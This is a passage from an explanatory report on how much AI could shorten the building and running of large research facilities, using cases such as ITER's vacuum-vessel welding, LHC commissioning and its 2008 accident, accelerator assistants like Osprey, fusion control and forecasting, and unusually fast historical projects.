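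Even the lifts, which depend heavily on data, use more conventional methods. Dozens of sensors record strain, tilt and clearance ten times a second. Engineers compare the readings with earlier lifts and with a simulation, and stop the crane if they see an unexpected difference. The sixth lift took 30 hours and the seventh took 24. An AI monitor might spot trouble sooner, but saving a few hours on a lift matters little when the module took half a year to prepare.

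### Welding the ring

The next large job is to join the nine sectors. An earlier plan was to weld them in groups of three and then join the groups. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER contracts Spain's ENSA for welding work* reports that the contract was awarded in October 2020 and was estimated to last 57 months, until mid-2025. Barabaschi rejected welding in groups of three because the vessel could have distorted in ways that engineers could not predict or control. Crews will now start welding the sectors together only after all nine are in place and clamped.

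ITER's *Westinghouse wins major contract for vacuum vessel welding* describes the new method. Twelve robots will work in three groups of four, at joints spaced evenly around the ring so that the pulling forces balance. Each group will weld part of its joint, then all three will move to the next joints. After nine joints, they will return to the first three and weld another portion. Once the outer wall is complete, the robots will repeat the process on the inner wall. Each weld is about 60 millimetres thick and 35 metres long.

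Westinghouse expects the work to take 30 months, with about 180 specialists working around the clock in three shifts, six days a week. The twelve robots will use a little more than 10 tonnes of filler metal, an average of about half a kilogram per working hour for all of them together. One automated torch running without a break can lay down roughly that much, so torch speed hardly affects the schedule. Most of the time must go to setting up, moving between joints, measuring how the ring has shifted and testing the welds with X-rays and ultrasound.

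AI could read the X-ray images as soon as technicians take them, or use each measurement to update the prediction of how the steel will move next. If the predictions became reliable enough, engineers might allow more welding between checks. Adding robots would be harder, because each one adds heat and leaves less time to correct a distortion before the next weld fixes it in place. Working seven days a week instead of six would add at most a sixth to the working hours.

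The schedule has little slack. ITER plans to start assembling the welding equipment in 2027, and according to ITER's *Making the invisible visible*, work inside the vessel should resume in early 2029, after the welding. Thirty months from mid-2027 would run until about the end of 2029, so either the early 2029 date assumes faster welding or some of the work will overlap. A serious distortion would delay the project by far more than the six months it has gained, because nobody could take the ring apart to machine the edges again.

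### Tunnels, concrete and building productivity

Fusion devices need unusual assembly, but every large research facility also needs ordinary building work. For a collider, much of that is tunnelling. Two machines bored the twin tunnels under the Chiltern Hills for HS2, Britain's new high-speed railway, between mid-2021 and early 2024. Each dug about 16 kilometres, averaging roughly 16 metres a day. At that rate, one machine would need more than 15 years to dig the 90.7-kilometre ring of CERN's Future Circular Collider, and eight machines would need about two years if nothing went wrong.

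A boring machine typically spends less than half its time cutting rock, because crews also have to install the tunnel lining, replace worn cutters and extend the supply lines behind the machine. AI could predict when a cutter will wear out or warn of bad rock ahead, and robots could install the lining faster. But boring with eight machines would take only about two of the fifteen or so years between the start of work on the collider and its first collisions. Building the shafts and caverns and installing equipment take up much of the rest, so doubling the boring speed would save a year at most.

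Concrete takes time to harden, which limits how fast construction can go. Builders usually judge its strength 28 days after pouring, but it gains roughly two thirds of that strength in the first week, so they can often remove the moulds and continue building much earlier. They can use temperature sensors and a model of the curing to tell when a particular section is strong enough, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Mixes that harden faster also release heat faster, and a thick foundation can crack if its core gets much hotter than its surface. Better planning can fit other work into the waiting time, but the curing reaction still sets a minimum wait.

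Past improvements in computing have done little for construction as a whole. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the rest of the economy had grown substantially. Inflation is hard to measure in construction, so they also counted houses built per worker. That measure was flat or falling too, so statistical error is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

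Over the same half-century, engineers replaced drawing boards with design software and gained easy access to simulation and scheduling programs. If easier calculation were enough to speed up building, some of the effect should have appeared by now. This is weaker evidence against AI that can also coordinate contractors, check work from photographs or direct robots, since earlier software did none of these well. A single project can improve quickly when the same crew repeats the same job, even in an industry that improves slowly, as happened with ITER's modules.

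### Robots in factories and on building sites

Robots have made most progress in workshops. A Chinese startup says its AI welding robot already works in more than 10 factories that make ships, bridges and steel structures (Xinhua, *At your service*, 2026). An offshore engineering company in Tianjin has begun using robots that recognise a joint by camera, plan the torch's path and adapt as they weld (Liu, *China's first homegrown offshore welding robots begin operations in Tianjin*, 2026). These robots handle varied pieces, which older factory robots could not do easily. But the number of factories does not show how fast or how well the robots weld, or how many hours of a welder's work they replace.

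In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a general-purpose humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That rate is close to useful for packing, where a worker can pick up a dropped part in seconds. It would be poor for work inside ITER's vessel, where crews must fit 100,000 clips, 21,000 small welded mounts and 9,000 clamps, mostly to hold sensors and their cables. At 96 percent success, a robot would leave 4,000 clips to redo. To leave only about ten, it would need 99.99 percent success.

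Models score lower on harder tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports how well language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If a job needed five such tasks in a row and each had the same independent chance of success, the robot would finish it about 8 percent of the time. The result is impressive for a general-purpose model that wasn't built to control a body, but a simulation leaves out dust, wear and loose cables.

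A building site is harder for a robot than a production line, where the same part arrives in the same place every minute. On a site, the robot has to travel to the work, the floor may be different from the day before, other crews need the same space, and the drawings may not match what is there. ITER, for example, will have to machine the rails that hold its divertor (the part that takes the plasma's exhaust heat) to fit the vessel's actual dimensions after welding. A robot could do that machining, but only after someone had surveyed the welded vessel.

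ITER is preparing specialised robots. ANS's *Godzilla is helping ITER prepare for tokamak assembly* describes a test machine that can lift 2.3 tonnes, which engineers use to try out tools for work inside the vessel. That work needs more than 30 types of tool, so engineers have been developing a way for a robot to change them quickly. Metrology News' *Giving Fusion Robots Eyes and Touch* adds that cameras and force sensors help such robots position heavy parts in tight spaces. Each robot does a narrow set of jobs that engineers have rehearsed on full-size models.

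Crews are already welding mounts for sensors and cables inside the installed modules, according to Abreu and Pitts. This first phase inside the vessel ends in mid-2027 and the second starts in early 2029, by which time general-purpose robots may be much better. They would help most with repetitive jobs, because hundreds of people cannot work in the vessel at once and robots could work through the night. ITER would still have to qualify each procedure on a mock-up first, and the first robots to fit a clip or weld a mount would need close supervision until their failure rate was known. Moving more of the work into factories may help sooner, since robots already weld well there and crews can correct mistakes before a part reaches the machine. But factory-built parts must be small enough for trucks, ships and cranes to carry. Europe had to build a workshop at ITER for its largest ring magnets,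 up to 24 metres across, because they were too big for public roads.

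## Running the machine and collecting enough data

After a machine is assembled and then commissioned, it may run for ten or twenty years before it has recorded enough data to answer the question that justified building it.

### Commissioning a superconducting ring

The LHC's ring has eight sectors, each about three kilometres long, which engineers cool and test separately. According to CERN's *Cryogenics*, some 10,000 tonnes of liquid nitrogen help bring the helium coolant down to 80 kelvin. Turbines then take it to 4.5 kelvin, and a last set of refrigeration units takes it to 1.9. The helium cools about 36,000 tonnes of magnets. Cooling one sector takes around seven weeks, including checks on the instruments and control systems. Warming a sector back to room temperature takes about four weeks, according to Schaeffer's *LS2 report* (2019).

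Pumps also have to remove almost all the gas from the beam pipes, because protons circulate for hours and any remaining gas would scatter them. At very low pressure, most of the gas still in the pipes seeps out of the metal walls, at a rate the pumps don't control.

The magnets then need training. A superconducting magnet rarely holds its full current on the first attempt. A small section of the coil overheats and stops superconducting, which engineers call a quench. The protection system then spreads the heat through the whole magnet to keep the coil from burning. The magnet usually tolerates a higher current next time, so engineers cool it and try again. CERN's *How to train your magnets* reports that the whole campaign involves about 1,600 circuits and 12,000 tests and takes eight or nine months. After a quench in one of the eight main dipole circuits, which bend the beam, the magnets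 need 8 to 12 hours to recover.

Those recoveries account for only part of the time. Before the 2015 restart, engineers expected about 100 quenches across all the dipoles to reach a beam energy of 6.5 trillion electronvolts (TeV), according to CERN Courier. That is about 12 per sector, or four to six days of cooling. Commissioning one dipole circuit took three to five weeks, so most of the time went into testing the protection systems and raising the current in stages. AI could judge each test result as soon as it came in, and might find tests that could safely run at the same time. Neither would help with a magnet that does not train. Before the run that began in 2022, engineers aimed for 7 TeV but settled for 6.8 after problems during training.

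Calibration comes last because it needs a particle beam. Physicists compare a detector's readings with the known properties of certain particles and correct the readings until the two agree.

### The accident of September 2008

During the LHC's first commissioning, protons began circulating on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a large helium leak opened in one sector while engineers were completing tests to allow the machine to run at 5 TeV per beam, according to CERN Courier's *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008).

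The probable cause of the September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was a defective electrical connection between two magnets. Nobody can be certain, because the resulting arc destroyed the connection. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) reports that helium then poured into the insulating vacuum around the magnets faster than the safety valves could release it, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports. Soot from the arcs spread through the beam pipes. Crews had to take 53 magnets to the surface and planned to rebuild 39 of them with new cores. CERN had spares, so it did not have to wait for a factory to make dozens of new magnets.

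CERN at first hoped to restart in early spring 2009. By December 2008 it expected to begin powering the repaired sector only at the end of June. In July it moved the restart to November and put the cost of repairs and new safety systems at about 40 million Swiss francs, according to Associated Press' *Restart of Large Hadron Collider now November* (2009). Beam returned on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the accident. The experiments soon had enough collisions to calibrate their detectors, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC is back* (2010). The research programme began on 30 March 2010.

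Warming and cooling a sector takes about 11 weeks at the rates above, or 18 percent of those 14 months. Any fault that forces engineers to open a cold magnet adds that delay to the repair time. AI would therefore save the most time by finding faults before the ring is cold.

After the accident, CERN's engineers developed two ways to detect a bad connection, one using small voltages and the other using unexplained heat in the helium. Software that watched the helium temperatures might have raised an alarm in time, if the existing sensors were precise enough. To monitor the voltages permanently, crews had to make and install about 2,000 new electronic crates and 160 kilometres of cable. The safety valves are a clearer case of a weakness that could have been found beforehand. CERN had designed them for a smaller leak, and a reviewer could have exposed the problem on paper by simulating a larger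 one. CERN later planned to enlarge the valve openings 40-fold, which meant cutting a new port in every dipole's casing.

### Osprey in the accelerator control room

Once a machine works, much of its lost time comes from faults that take operators a while to understand. *Can AI Keep Accelerators in Line?* (McDonald, 2025) describes an accelerator in California that stopped during an experiment. After trying everything they could think of, the operators called a retired colleague in Hawaii, who told them to unplug an overheated box behind a rack in sector 32. Los Alamos National Laboratory is building an assistant from more than 30 years of its own operating logs to keep such knowledge available after staff retire.

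Osprey, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is further along. It lets operators give instructions to an accelerator in ordinary language. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025), in *Osprey*, describe four steps:

1. A language model condenses the conversation into a short, defined task.
2. It checks each available tool and passes on only the relevant ones, so that a large collection of tools does not overwhelm it.
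3. It writes a complete plan, showing which step depends on which, before it does anything. The operator can edit or reject the plan.
4. It carries out the plan, often by writing and running code, and keeps a record of every step.

The laboratory first used Osprey at its Advanced Light Source, a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. The control system has over 230,000 readings and settings. When the beam is interrupted, each station loses at least 30 minutes, which adds up to at least 20 hours of instrument time across 40 stations.

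In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) gave Osprey a real task, which was to find out whether opening and closing the gaps in the ring's X-ray-producing magnets changed the size of the beam. From one written request, Osprey found the right channels among thousands, looked up three days of past gap settings, wrote a script to move the magnets, ran it with an operator's approval and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes, compared with the several hours an expert usually needs.

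The measurement still took about an hour, because each magnet had to settle for five seconds at every new gap. If preparation had taken four hours, the job would have gone from five hours to just over one, so preparing a hundred times faster would make the whole job about five times faster. The experiment did not measure whether users got more beam time. Staff can prepare scripts while the beam serves other people, so much of the time saved is probably staff time.

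Osprey has spread quickly. The Department of Energy lists eight facilities that have installed it and expects it to answer operators' queries more than 100 times faster once it is fully deployed. Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost* lists 16 partner institutions for the project's next phase. Neither source gives a figure for beam hours gained.

Facilities also differ in how much they let the software do. The Advanced Light Source requires an operator to approve every change to the machine. At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, Osprey also allows an agent to write settings directly, according to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026). The Chicago facility's experimental stations use a queue that admits one set of commands at a time, but its accelerator has looser protection against two programs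 acting at once.

### Tuning the beam

Operators also spend time adjusting magnets until enough of the beam reaches its target. The usual machine-learning method for this is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model fitted to the settings tried so far predicts how well untried settings would work and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program tries the most promising setting, adds the result to the model and repeats.

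*Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that at SuperKEKB, an electron-positron collider in Japan, computing took negligible time compared with measuring the beam at each setting, so the way to save time was to try fewer settings. The developers also had to keep the tool from trying settings that would scatter too many particles and trigger an emergency shutdown of the beam.

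Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, cut the number of trials needed to tune the beam at TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre. A physics model of the accelerator calculated the focusing settings within seconds, so the optimiser had to find only the steering settings. In three tests with real beam, this took four to six times fewer trials than using the optimiser for all the settings, and on average more than nine tenths of the beam got through.

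The largest claim about AI at light sources concerns SLAC, the California laboratory that runs the LCLS X-ray laser. The Department of Energy says AI there adapts the beam to each experiment "orders-of-magnitude" faster, but does not say how many hours this saves. The benefit depends on how much time tuning takes now. If a facility spends 5 percent of its schedule on tuning, tuning five times faster would free 4 percent for experiments.

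*Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) proposes using AI to cut downtime by about 30 percent by the time the upgraded LHC starts. If a machine is down for 20 percent of its schedule, that cut would raise its running time from 80 to 86 percent and yield 7.5 percent more data.

### PACMAN and the DIII-D tokamak

A fusion plasma changes too fast for a human operator to steer. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) introduces PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a common framework for AI controllers on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego.

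PACMAN has four blocks. The first collects plasma measurements and checks them for errors. The second runs the AI models, the third turns their output into commands, and the fourth applies safety limits and passes the commands to the heating, gas and magnet systems. If an essential sensor fails, the model that needs it does not run. If two controllers ask for conflicting actions, PACMAN takes neither action and informs the operators. The team admits that doing nothing can be more dangerous than doing the wrong thing.

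The paper describes five experiments on the real machine.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and heat insulation | Set the heating power by a strategy learned in simulation | 0.8 ms |
| Tearing modes | Predicted the instability and redirected microwaves to prevent it | 0.6 ms |
| Bursts at the plasma edge | Predicted them and warned a separate controller | 0.2 ms |
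| Waves driven by fast particles | Detected them and adjusted the heating | 0.65 ms |
| Density and rotation | Chose heating and gas to match a target across the whole plasma | 15 ms |

In a tearing mode, magnetic field lines break and rejoin as islands that let heat escape. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict tearing modes using 6,050 past plasma pulses, called shots, of which 1,476 had developed the instability. In tests on past data, the model predicted most tearing modes more than 500 milliseconds ahead. The controller needs about 200 milliseconds to redirect the microwaves and change the plasma.

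The team then tried it in 11 new shots. When the predicted risk passed 10 percent, one microwave source switched to heating the place where the islands form, and others joined as the risk rose. Three shots in previously unstable conditions stayed stable. The model's predictions were right in 9 of the 11 shots. Both errors came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability set off the tearing mode. With so few shots, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 100 percent.

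Neither paper reports any gain in plasma time, but the training data give a rough upper limit. If every shot with a tearing mode had been useless and the controller had prevented every tearing mode, the number of useful shots would have risen by 32 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because physicists learn from a shot before it goes unstable and sometimes want to study the instability.

### How evidence grows with exposure

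A machine that runs without faults still has to collect enough data. Physicists usually look for a small number of interesting events, the signal, among many ordinary ones that look similar, the background. Suppose a detector records *s* signal events and *b* background events a year. After *t* years it has *st* signal events. The background averages *bt*, but chance makes it vary by about √(*bt*). The significance *Z* measures how far the signal stands out from that variation:

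*Z* = *st* / √(*bt*) = (*s*/√*b*) √*t*

Physicists express the statistical significance of a signal, *Z*, in standard deviations and normally claim a discovery at five. Because *Z* grows with the square root of the exposure, doubling *Z* takes four times the data. With 10 signal events and 100 background events a year, a detector reaches one standard deviation after a year, two after four years and five after 25 years.

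Better analysis changes the first factor, *s*/√*b*. If a program keeps a fraction ε*ₛ* of the signal and ε*_b* of the background, it multiplies *Z* by ε*ₛ*/√ε*_b*. Keeping 80 percent of the signal and 20 percent of the background raises *Z* by a factor of 1.8. Getting the same gain by running longer would take 3.2 times the data.

In general, making an analysis *f* times as sensitive has the same effect as collecting *f*² times the data. A 1.5-fold improvement is equivalent to 2.25 times the data, so it could reach in 5.3 years the sensitivity that would otherwise take a 12-year run. Improving the analysis is one of the few ways faster thinking can directly replace machine time, and it works on both existing and future data.

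Better analysis can extract only so much from a given set of data. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test does better than one that compares how probable the data are under each. Once an analysis comes close to that test, a more capable AI can extract little more, and further improvement requires new data.

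Running longer has a limit too. If physicists know the expected background only to within a fraction δ, that error grows in step with the background:

*Z* = *st* / √(*bt* + (δ*bt*)²)

The significance *Z* cannot rise above *s*/(δ*b*), however long the machine runs. With 10 signal and 100 background events a year and a background uncertainty δ of 5 percent, the limit is two standard deviations, so this detector would never make a discovery. Reducing δ to 1 percent raises the limit to 10. Some of the uncertainty comes from theoretical calculations, which AI could improve without any beam time.

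### Pairs of Higgs bosons

The search for pairs of Higgs bosons is a test of the square-root rule. Pairs are more than a thousand times rarer than single Higgs bosons at the LHC, and their rate depends on how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. Physicists want to measure this self-interaction because it is relevant to how the early universe evolved. After an upgrade, the LHC's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each aim to collect 3 inverse attobarns of data, a measure of the number of collisions.

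The projection published in 2019 gave a combined significance of about 4 standard deviations for 3 inverse attobarns of data. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (ATLAS and CMS collaborations, 2025) raised it to 7.2, or 7.6 with some further expected improvements in identifying particles. It also gives 6.0 for 2 inverse attobarns, which the square-root rule would scale to 7.3 at 3 inverse attobarns, close to the projected 7.2.

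Raising the projected significance from 4 to 7.2 standard deviations is a 1.8-fold improvement, equivalent to collecting 3.2 times as much data. Under the old projection, the two experiments would have needed about 4.7 inverse attobarns each to reach five standard deviations, far more than the upgraded machine is due to deliver. Under the new one, they need about 1.4 each, less than half the data planned for the run.

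Part of the increase comes from how the collaborations combined their results. ATLAS alone reaches 4.3 standard deviations and CMS alone reaches 4.2. Adding these in quadrature as independent results, √(4.3² + 4.2²), gives 6.0. The published figure is 7.2 because, for most kinds of Higgs decay, the collaborations assumed that both experiments would match whichever had the better analysis. That assumption is reasonable, since each can copy the other's methods, but without it the improvement is a factor of 1.5, equivalent to 2.25 times as much data.

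Machine learning's share of this improvement is unknown because the collaborations do not separate the contributions. They single out deep-learning programs that identify the sprays of particles left by a Higgs decay, including overlapping sprays, but they also credit better analysis in general. The projection also assumes that CMS will gain from an improved trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record. The collaborations do estimate the effect of one step separately. Identifying two types of particle 5 percent better would raise the total from 7.2 to 7.6, the same gain as collecting 11 percent more data.

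These are projections for a run that has not begun. The collaborations also assume that theorists will halve many of the uncertainties in their calculations. Those uncertainties are the largest source of error in most of the projected measurements of how single Higgs bosons interact with other particles, so AI may improve these measurements more by helping with the calculations than by sorting collisions.

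Under the square-root rule, the gains from running a machine better look modest. The 7.5 percent increase in data from reducing downtime would raise *Z* by less than 4 percent.

### Forecasting a fusion shot

Simulation can replace some experiments if it predicts their results well enough. The best-known test of such predictions was at the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires a giant laser to crush a millimetre-sized capsule of fusion fuel. On 5 December 2022, a shot there released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light. It was the first to produce more energy than the laser delivered, a result the laboratory calls ignition.

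*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that a model had forecast ignition as the most likely outcome of a shot at the facility. The model put the probability at 74 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Imperial College London describes a forecast of around 50 percent a week before the shot, far higher than for any earlier design.

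The forecast combined large physics simulations with results from earlier shots. The simulations showed how the energy released depends on the laser, the capsule and small flaws in either, and a neural network learned to reproduce them quickly. The earlier shots showed how large those flaws tend to be in practice. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, call the result "data-informed uncertainty". The model applied this uncertainty to the new design and calculated how often the simulated shots ignited.

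One success is only weak evidence that 74 percent was the right probability. It favours the model over a forecast of 50 percent by only 0.74 to 0.5, or about 1.5 to 1. To check the model properly, physicists would need to compare many forecasts with their outcomes, including some failures.

Even so, such forecasts could save a lot of laser time. If each shot has a 10 percent chance of success, designers will need 10 shots on average to get one success. If the model lets them pick designs with a 70 percent chance, they will need about 1.4.

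The saving depends on having earlier shots that resemble the new one. A different capsule material or a much longer laser pulse may introduce flaws that no previous shot revealed. When a plasma heats itself strongly, small errors in the simulated physics can also change the result a great deal. Physicists can use the model to find where its predictions are most uncertain and choose the next shot accordingly, but they still have to fire it.

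### Travel, rare decays and supernovae

Some waits depend on nature's own timing. A spacecraft that takes the cheapest direct route from Earth to another planet follows half of an ellipse around the Sun. Kepler's third law gives the travel time in years:

*t* = ½ ((1 + *r*)/2)^(3/2)

Here *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's. The trip takes about 6 years to Saturn and 31 to Neptune. Voyager 2 reached Neptune in 12 years because it gained speed from the planets it passed. A more powerful rocket also shortens the trip. AI can search for better routes before launch. After launch, the spacecraft has little fuel to change its arrival date, so its scientists have to wait.

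Rare decays set a similar limit. Physicists are looking for a form of radioactive decay, neutrinoless double beta decay, that would show that neutrinos are their own antiparticles. If a sample has *n* atoms with half-life *T*, the expected number of decays a year is

*R* = *n* ln 2 / *T*

A tonne of germanium-76 contains about 7.9 × 10²⁷ atoms. Experiments have ruled out half-lives below about 10²⁶ years for its neutrinoless double beta decay. If the true value is 10²⁸ years, a perfect detector with no background would record one decay every 1.8 years on average, and collecting five would take about nine years. Better analysis could not shorten that wait, because the decays have to happen first. Ten tonnes would cut it to less than a year, but somebody would have to enrich the germanium and build the larger detector.

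No amount of money can make a supernova happen sooner. Astronomers expect one to three a century in our galaxy, and the last one people are known to have seen appeared in 1604. In 1987 detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from a supernova in a neighbouring galaxy, and physicists still study them. At two supernovae a century, a neutrino detector that runs for 20 years has about a one in three chance of seeing one in our own galaxy. The burst of neutrinos lasts about ten seconds, so the most software can do in advance is keep the detector running and ready to record it.

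## The fastest projects and what stronger AI could change

A few builders have finished very large machines in a fraction of the usual time, so natural processes such as cooling and curing cannot explain all of the time that similar projects take. These fast projects give a rough measure of how much delay people could avoid even without better AI.

### The B Reactor

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium, and it supplied plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The chemical company DuPont designed and built it. According to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020), construction began in October 1943, crews loaded the fuel 11 months later, and the chain reaction started on 26 September 1944. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives a construction start of 7 June 1943,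 which would mean the project took almost 16 months. The reactor started up less than 22 months after the world's first reactor, a test pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942.

The reactor lost power within hours of starting because xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had put in 2,004 fuel tubes, although the physicists thought about 1,500 would be enough, and loading the spare tubes overcame the xenon. The reactor still did not reach full power until February 1945, but without the spare tubes DuPont would probably have had to rebuild the core. A better simulation might have predicted the xenon, but the engineers protected the schedule by building in extra capacity, without having identified the problem.

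The government got its site just as quickly. Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford* recounts that a federal court approved the land seizure on 23 February 1943, and that on 6 March residents received letters giving most of them 30 days to leave.

About 2,000 people lost their homes. The Wanapum, who had lived in the valley for thousands of years, lost access to it. The military let them fish there at first but withdrew permission after two years. Many farmers sued over the compensation, and the courts often doubled it. By contrast, the partners in the Thirty Meter Telescope chose Mauna Kea in 2009 and still cannot build there.

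Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate* puts the cost of completing Hanford's cleanup at $364 billion to $589.4 billion, with active work lasting until fiscal 2086. Hanford produced most of its plutonium during the Cold War, so wartime haste explains only part of that cost.

### Fermilab's Main Ring

Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, built its first large accelerator in peacetime. A small group under the physicist Robert Wilson began work on 15 June 1967. The Main Ring, four miles around, reached its design energy of 200 GeV on 1 March 1972, ahead of schedule and under its $250 million budget (Fermilab, 2017).

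The budget was low because the government had already cut the project. An earlier design from Berkeley would have cost about $340 million. According to Wilson and Kolb's *Building Fermilab*, officials cut the number of target stations from five to three, reduced the beam's intensity by a factor of three and dropped a large particle detector. Wilson's team then designed each component, and an independent engineer, Bill Brobeck, priced it. If a component cost too much, the team had to redesign it, because Wilson had ruled out arguing with Brobeck. They repeated this for a few months until the total came to $250 million. AI could now run many more rounds of design and pricing in a week.

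Wilson's cost-cutting caused trouble later. He had chosen compact magnets with insulation only about two millimetres thick, and crews installed them in freezing and then humid weather. On 22 April 1971, six days after the last magnet went in, two of them short-circuited. Crews replaced about 350 of the 1,014 magnets by July, and roughly half within two years. In Fermilab's *Main Ring period* (2017), Ryuji Yamada, a physicist on the project, attributes the failures mainly to poor quality control of the joints in the copper conductors.

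Cutting out bad magnets created a new fault by leaving slivers of steel in the beam pipe. The slivers stood up in the magnetic field and blocked the beam. The staff tried to send a ferret through the pipe with a cleaning line, but it refused to go in. They then blew a cable through with compressed air and used it to pull a magnet along the pipe, which took about a month. At one point Wilson told Yamada that the laboratory might have to close.

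### A data centre, a reactor and a light source

The AI company xAI says it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. The company moved into an empty appliance factory, so it did not have to construct a building. It ran portable gas turbines while it waited for more grid power, and environmental lawyers objected that the turbines had no air permits.

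China builds power reactors faster than most countries. Unit 5 at Tianwan, on the east coast, took about 56 months from first concrete in December 2015 to commercial operation in September 2020. Reactors worldwide have taken about 90 months on average. Chinese crews had already built many reactors from the same family of designs as Tianwan 5.

China's High Energy Photon Source, near Beijing, is more like the machines that scientists wait for. It is a ring 1.36 kilometres around that produces X-rays for research. Construction began in June 2019, and the ring produced its first X-rays about 64 months later, in October 2024. NSLS-II, a smaller ring on Long Island in the United States, also took about 64 months, between 2009 and 2014.

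The closest comparison to the Main Ring is CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron, which is about the same size. CERN's members approved it in February 1971, and it reached 400 GeV in June 1976.

| Project | Typical or comparable time | Fast case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reactor | 90 months (average power reactor) | 12 to 16 months (B Reactor) | about 6 to 7.5 |
| AI data centre | 24 months (estimate given to xAI) | 4 months (Colossus) | 6 |
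| Power reactor | 90 months (world average) | 56 months (Tianwan 5) | 1.6 |
| Proton accelerator | 64 months (Super Proton Synchrotron) | 56 months (Main Ring) | 1.1 |
| X-ray light source | 64 months (NSLS-II) | 64 months (High Energy Photon Source) | 1.0 |

### How much of the delay is avoidable

If *R* is the ratio of the ordinary time to the fast project's time, the fast project saved a share 1 − 1/*R* of the ordinary time. The saving was 83 percent for Colossus, 38 percent for Tianwan 5, about 12 percent for the Main Ring and zero for the light source. The largest ratios come from the weakest comparisons. The B Reactor, for example, was a much simpler machine than a power reactor, because it generated no electricity and had neither a high-pressure vessel nor a modern containment building.

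Picking the fastest cases also inflates the ratios. Suppose the times for one kind of project follow a skewed (lognormal) distribution, with two thirds of them between 0.67 and 1.5 times the median. The fastest of 20 such projects would typically finish in a little under half the median time, a ratio of about 2.1, even if its managers had no special method. The fastest of 400 would typically have a ratio above 3. The table also omits rushed projects that failed, as Fermilab nearly did.

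Repetition explains much of China's speed in building reactors. China's Sanmen 1, the first AP1000 to enter service anywhere, took about 113 months to build, twice as long as Tianwan 5 and nearly as long as the 125 months at Vogtle. China was slow when the design was new, even with the same regulator and state-owned builders.

Some of the fast projects faced lighter review. Hanford had no public review, and Fermilab broke ground on the Main Ring in October 1969, three months before the National Environmental Policy Act took effect. The timelines for all five projects also start after the decision to build, so they leave out the years in which projects such as the Thirty Meter Telescope lose most of their time.

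The fast projects also wasted time, which creates an error in the opposite direction. After installing the last magnet, Fermilab took ten and a half months to reach its design energy, largely because of bad joints and their consequences. If inspection had saved half that time, the ring would have taken about 51 months and the ratio would have been 1.25.

For the period after approval, the record supports a speedup of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times for a machine that builders have made before, and much less for a one-off. None of these projects had AI that could design, direct and build, so the table doesn't show the limit of what such AI could do.

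### Factories that build more factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that strong AI would lead to an "industrial explosion" in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then run factories that make more robots and factories, copying the whole system about once a year. Molecular-scale machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

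*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a similar case from US government data. Binder's first premise is that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People have operated machines remotely since the 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery, so Binder argues that hardware isn't what limits robots. Today's models fall well short of the AI he describes, as the simulated humanoid tests showed.

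His second premise is that robot labour will be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Even a robot working at a third of human speed for 40 hours a week would pay for itself in about a year and a half. For work on a one-off machine, though, the robot's price matters less than the cost of proving each procedure on a mock-up.

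For the third premise, which concerns growth, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if it needed no workers. He finds that with American production methods of 2017, output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because it consumes about four fifths of its output. If an automated economy consumed half, its output would still double every 20 months.

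A simple model relates this to the table. Let each unit of capacity order new capacity at a rate *r* per year, which arrives after a construction time of *L* years. Steady growth at a rate *g* then requires

*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*)

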